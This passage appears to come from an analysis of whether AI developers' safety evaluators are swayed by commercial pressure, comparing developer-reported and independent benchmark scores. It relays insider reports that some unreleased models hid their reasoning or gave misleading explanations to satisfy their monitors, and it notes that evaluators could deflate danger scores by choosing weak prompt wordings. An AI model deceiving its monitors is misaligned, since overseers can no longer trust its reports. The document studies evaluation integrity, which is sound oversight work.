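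Two signs of capture can also share an innocent cause. Inexperienced evaluators might overstate findings in their first drafts and misjudge evidence that outsiders later regrade, so the checker shouldn't treat those two signs as independent evidence of capture.

### What employees told Axios

In November 2026, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources at or close to OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said some unreleased models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that some of the insiders thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reported that several employees feared executives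 would put profits before safety, and thought those executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had also delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. IBTimes UK noted that the report included no response from executives to the fear about profits.

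This testimony deserves some weight. The sources disagreed about what to do, so they were probably not repeating an agreed message. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and the price fell below the offer price for the first time on the day the report appeared. Any source who owned those shares was speaking against their own financial interest. The complaint also dates back to at least May 2025, when more than a dozen AI professionals told CNBC about growing pressure on development timelines (*AI research takes a backseat to profits*, published by NBC Los Angeles).

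The published accounts are weak evidence of capture. Employees feared what executives would do, but nobody described a particular finding that someone had softened. Readers also can't tell how many of the sources were evaluators, or how many colleagues would have disagreed with them. Reporters look for worried people, who are also more likely to talk to them. If anything, the accounts suggest that some people inside both companies have not been captured, since they still see the danger and object to it.

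The companies' replies also don't show whether a team has been captured. A company whose requirements "could" slow releases might have strong evaluators or weak ones. A delay to training is better evidence, because someone with access to the records could find out who asked for it and why. A board member who read the Axios report could check its main allegation by using the anonymous survey to ask evaluators whether an executive has rejected one of their findings for commercial reasons, and which one. She could then trace that finding through the drafts.

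### Do developers report better results than outsiders?

Outsiders can also compare developers' published scores with scores obtained by other people. Researchers who made similar comparisons in education and medicine found larger effects than many people would expect.

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of school programmes. The average effect in studies that developers had run or paid for was 1.7 times as large as in independent studies of the same programme. According to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, an earlier version of the analysis covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones, and 18 programmes had both kinds. Wolf and colleagues also found some evidence that developers suppress disappointing results. Wolf suspected that a company might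 relabel a failed trial as a "pilot" and file it away.

In medicine, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. This doesn't prove bias, because companies may fully fund trials they expect to succeed. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises a review of 48 papers that is closer to the worry about AI evaluators. The review found that industry-sponsored studies were also less likely to find harms.

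Published results for AI models often have nothing to be compared with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the 5% the researchers allowed in 94 of 181 groups. That count includes differences in either direction, and some may have come from different test settings. This was hard to check because, on 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, developers disclosed none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Outsiders disclosed an average of 16.6% of them.

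Outside tests often produce substantially lower scores than developers report, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which cites work by Mai and Liang. In an older example from *GardenBench* (2026), outsiders measured 65.22% on a broad knowledge test for which Google's paper on its Gemini models reported 71.8%.

A more systematic test found little evidence that developers were training for the benchmarks they report or publishing only flattering scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimated ability on nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported publicly with their estimated ability on ten that those developers had not. Either practice should have made models look better on the reported benchmarks. They did look better, by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at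 the rate the researchers estimated, but the difference was not statistically significant (p-values from 0.10 to 0.37).

The study covered only 19 benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The research group Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself, so selective reporting by developers could not have affected those scores. Google DeepMind paid for the study and employed two of its five authors, which is a reason for someone else to repeat it.

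In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small text-comparison and search models on 11 tasks, using about 40 reasonable wordings of the instructions for each task. For most models, the published scores tended to be above the median for those wordings, although some were far below it. A favourable score might arise because a developer reports the score from the wording that worked best during development, without meaning to mislead anyone.

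*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a more deliberate kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer. But according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit".

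All these AI studies concern abilities that companies want to advertise, so bias would push the scores up. On Heron's 200 questions, bias would instead lower the score, and a team could use the same methods to do this, for example by trying 40 ways of asking and reporting one that got little out of the model. None of these studies measured whether developers do this, because none compared a developer's danger scores with an outsider's scores for the same model.

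A regulator could compare an inside team's findings with an outside team's by giving both the same version of a model, without safeguards, and the same time to test it. At present, the developer would have to agree. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats.
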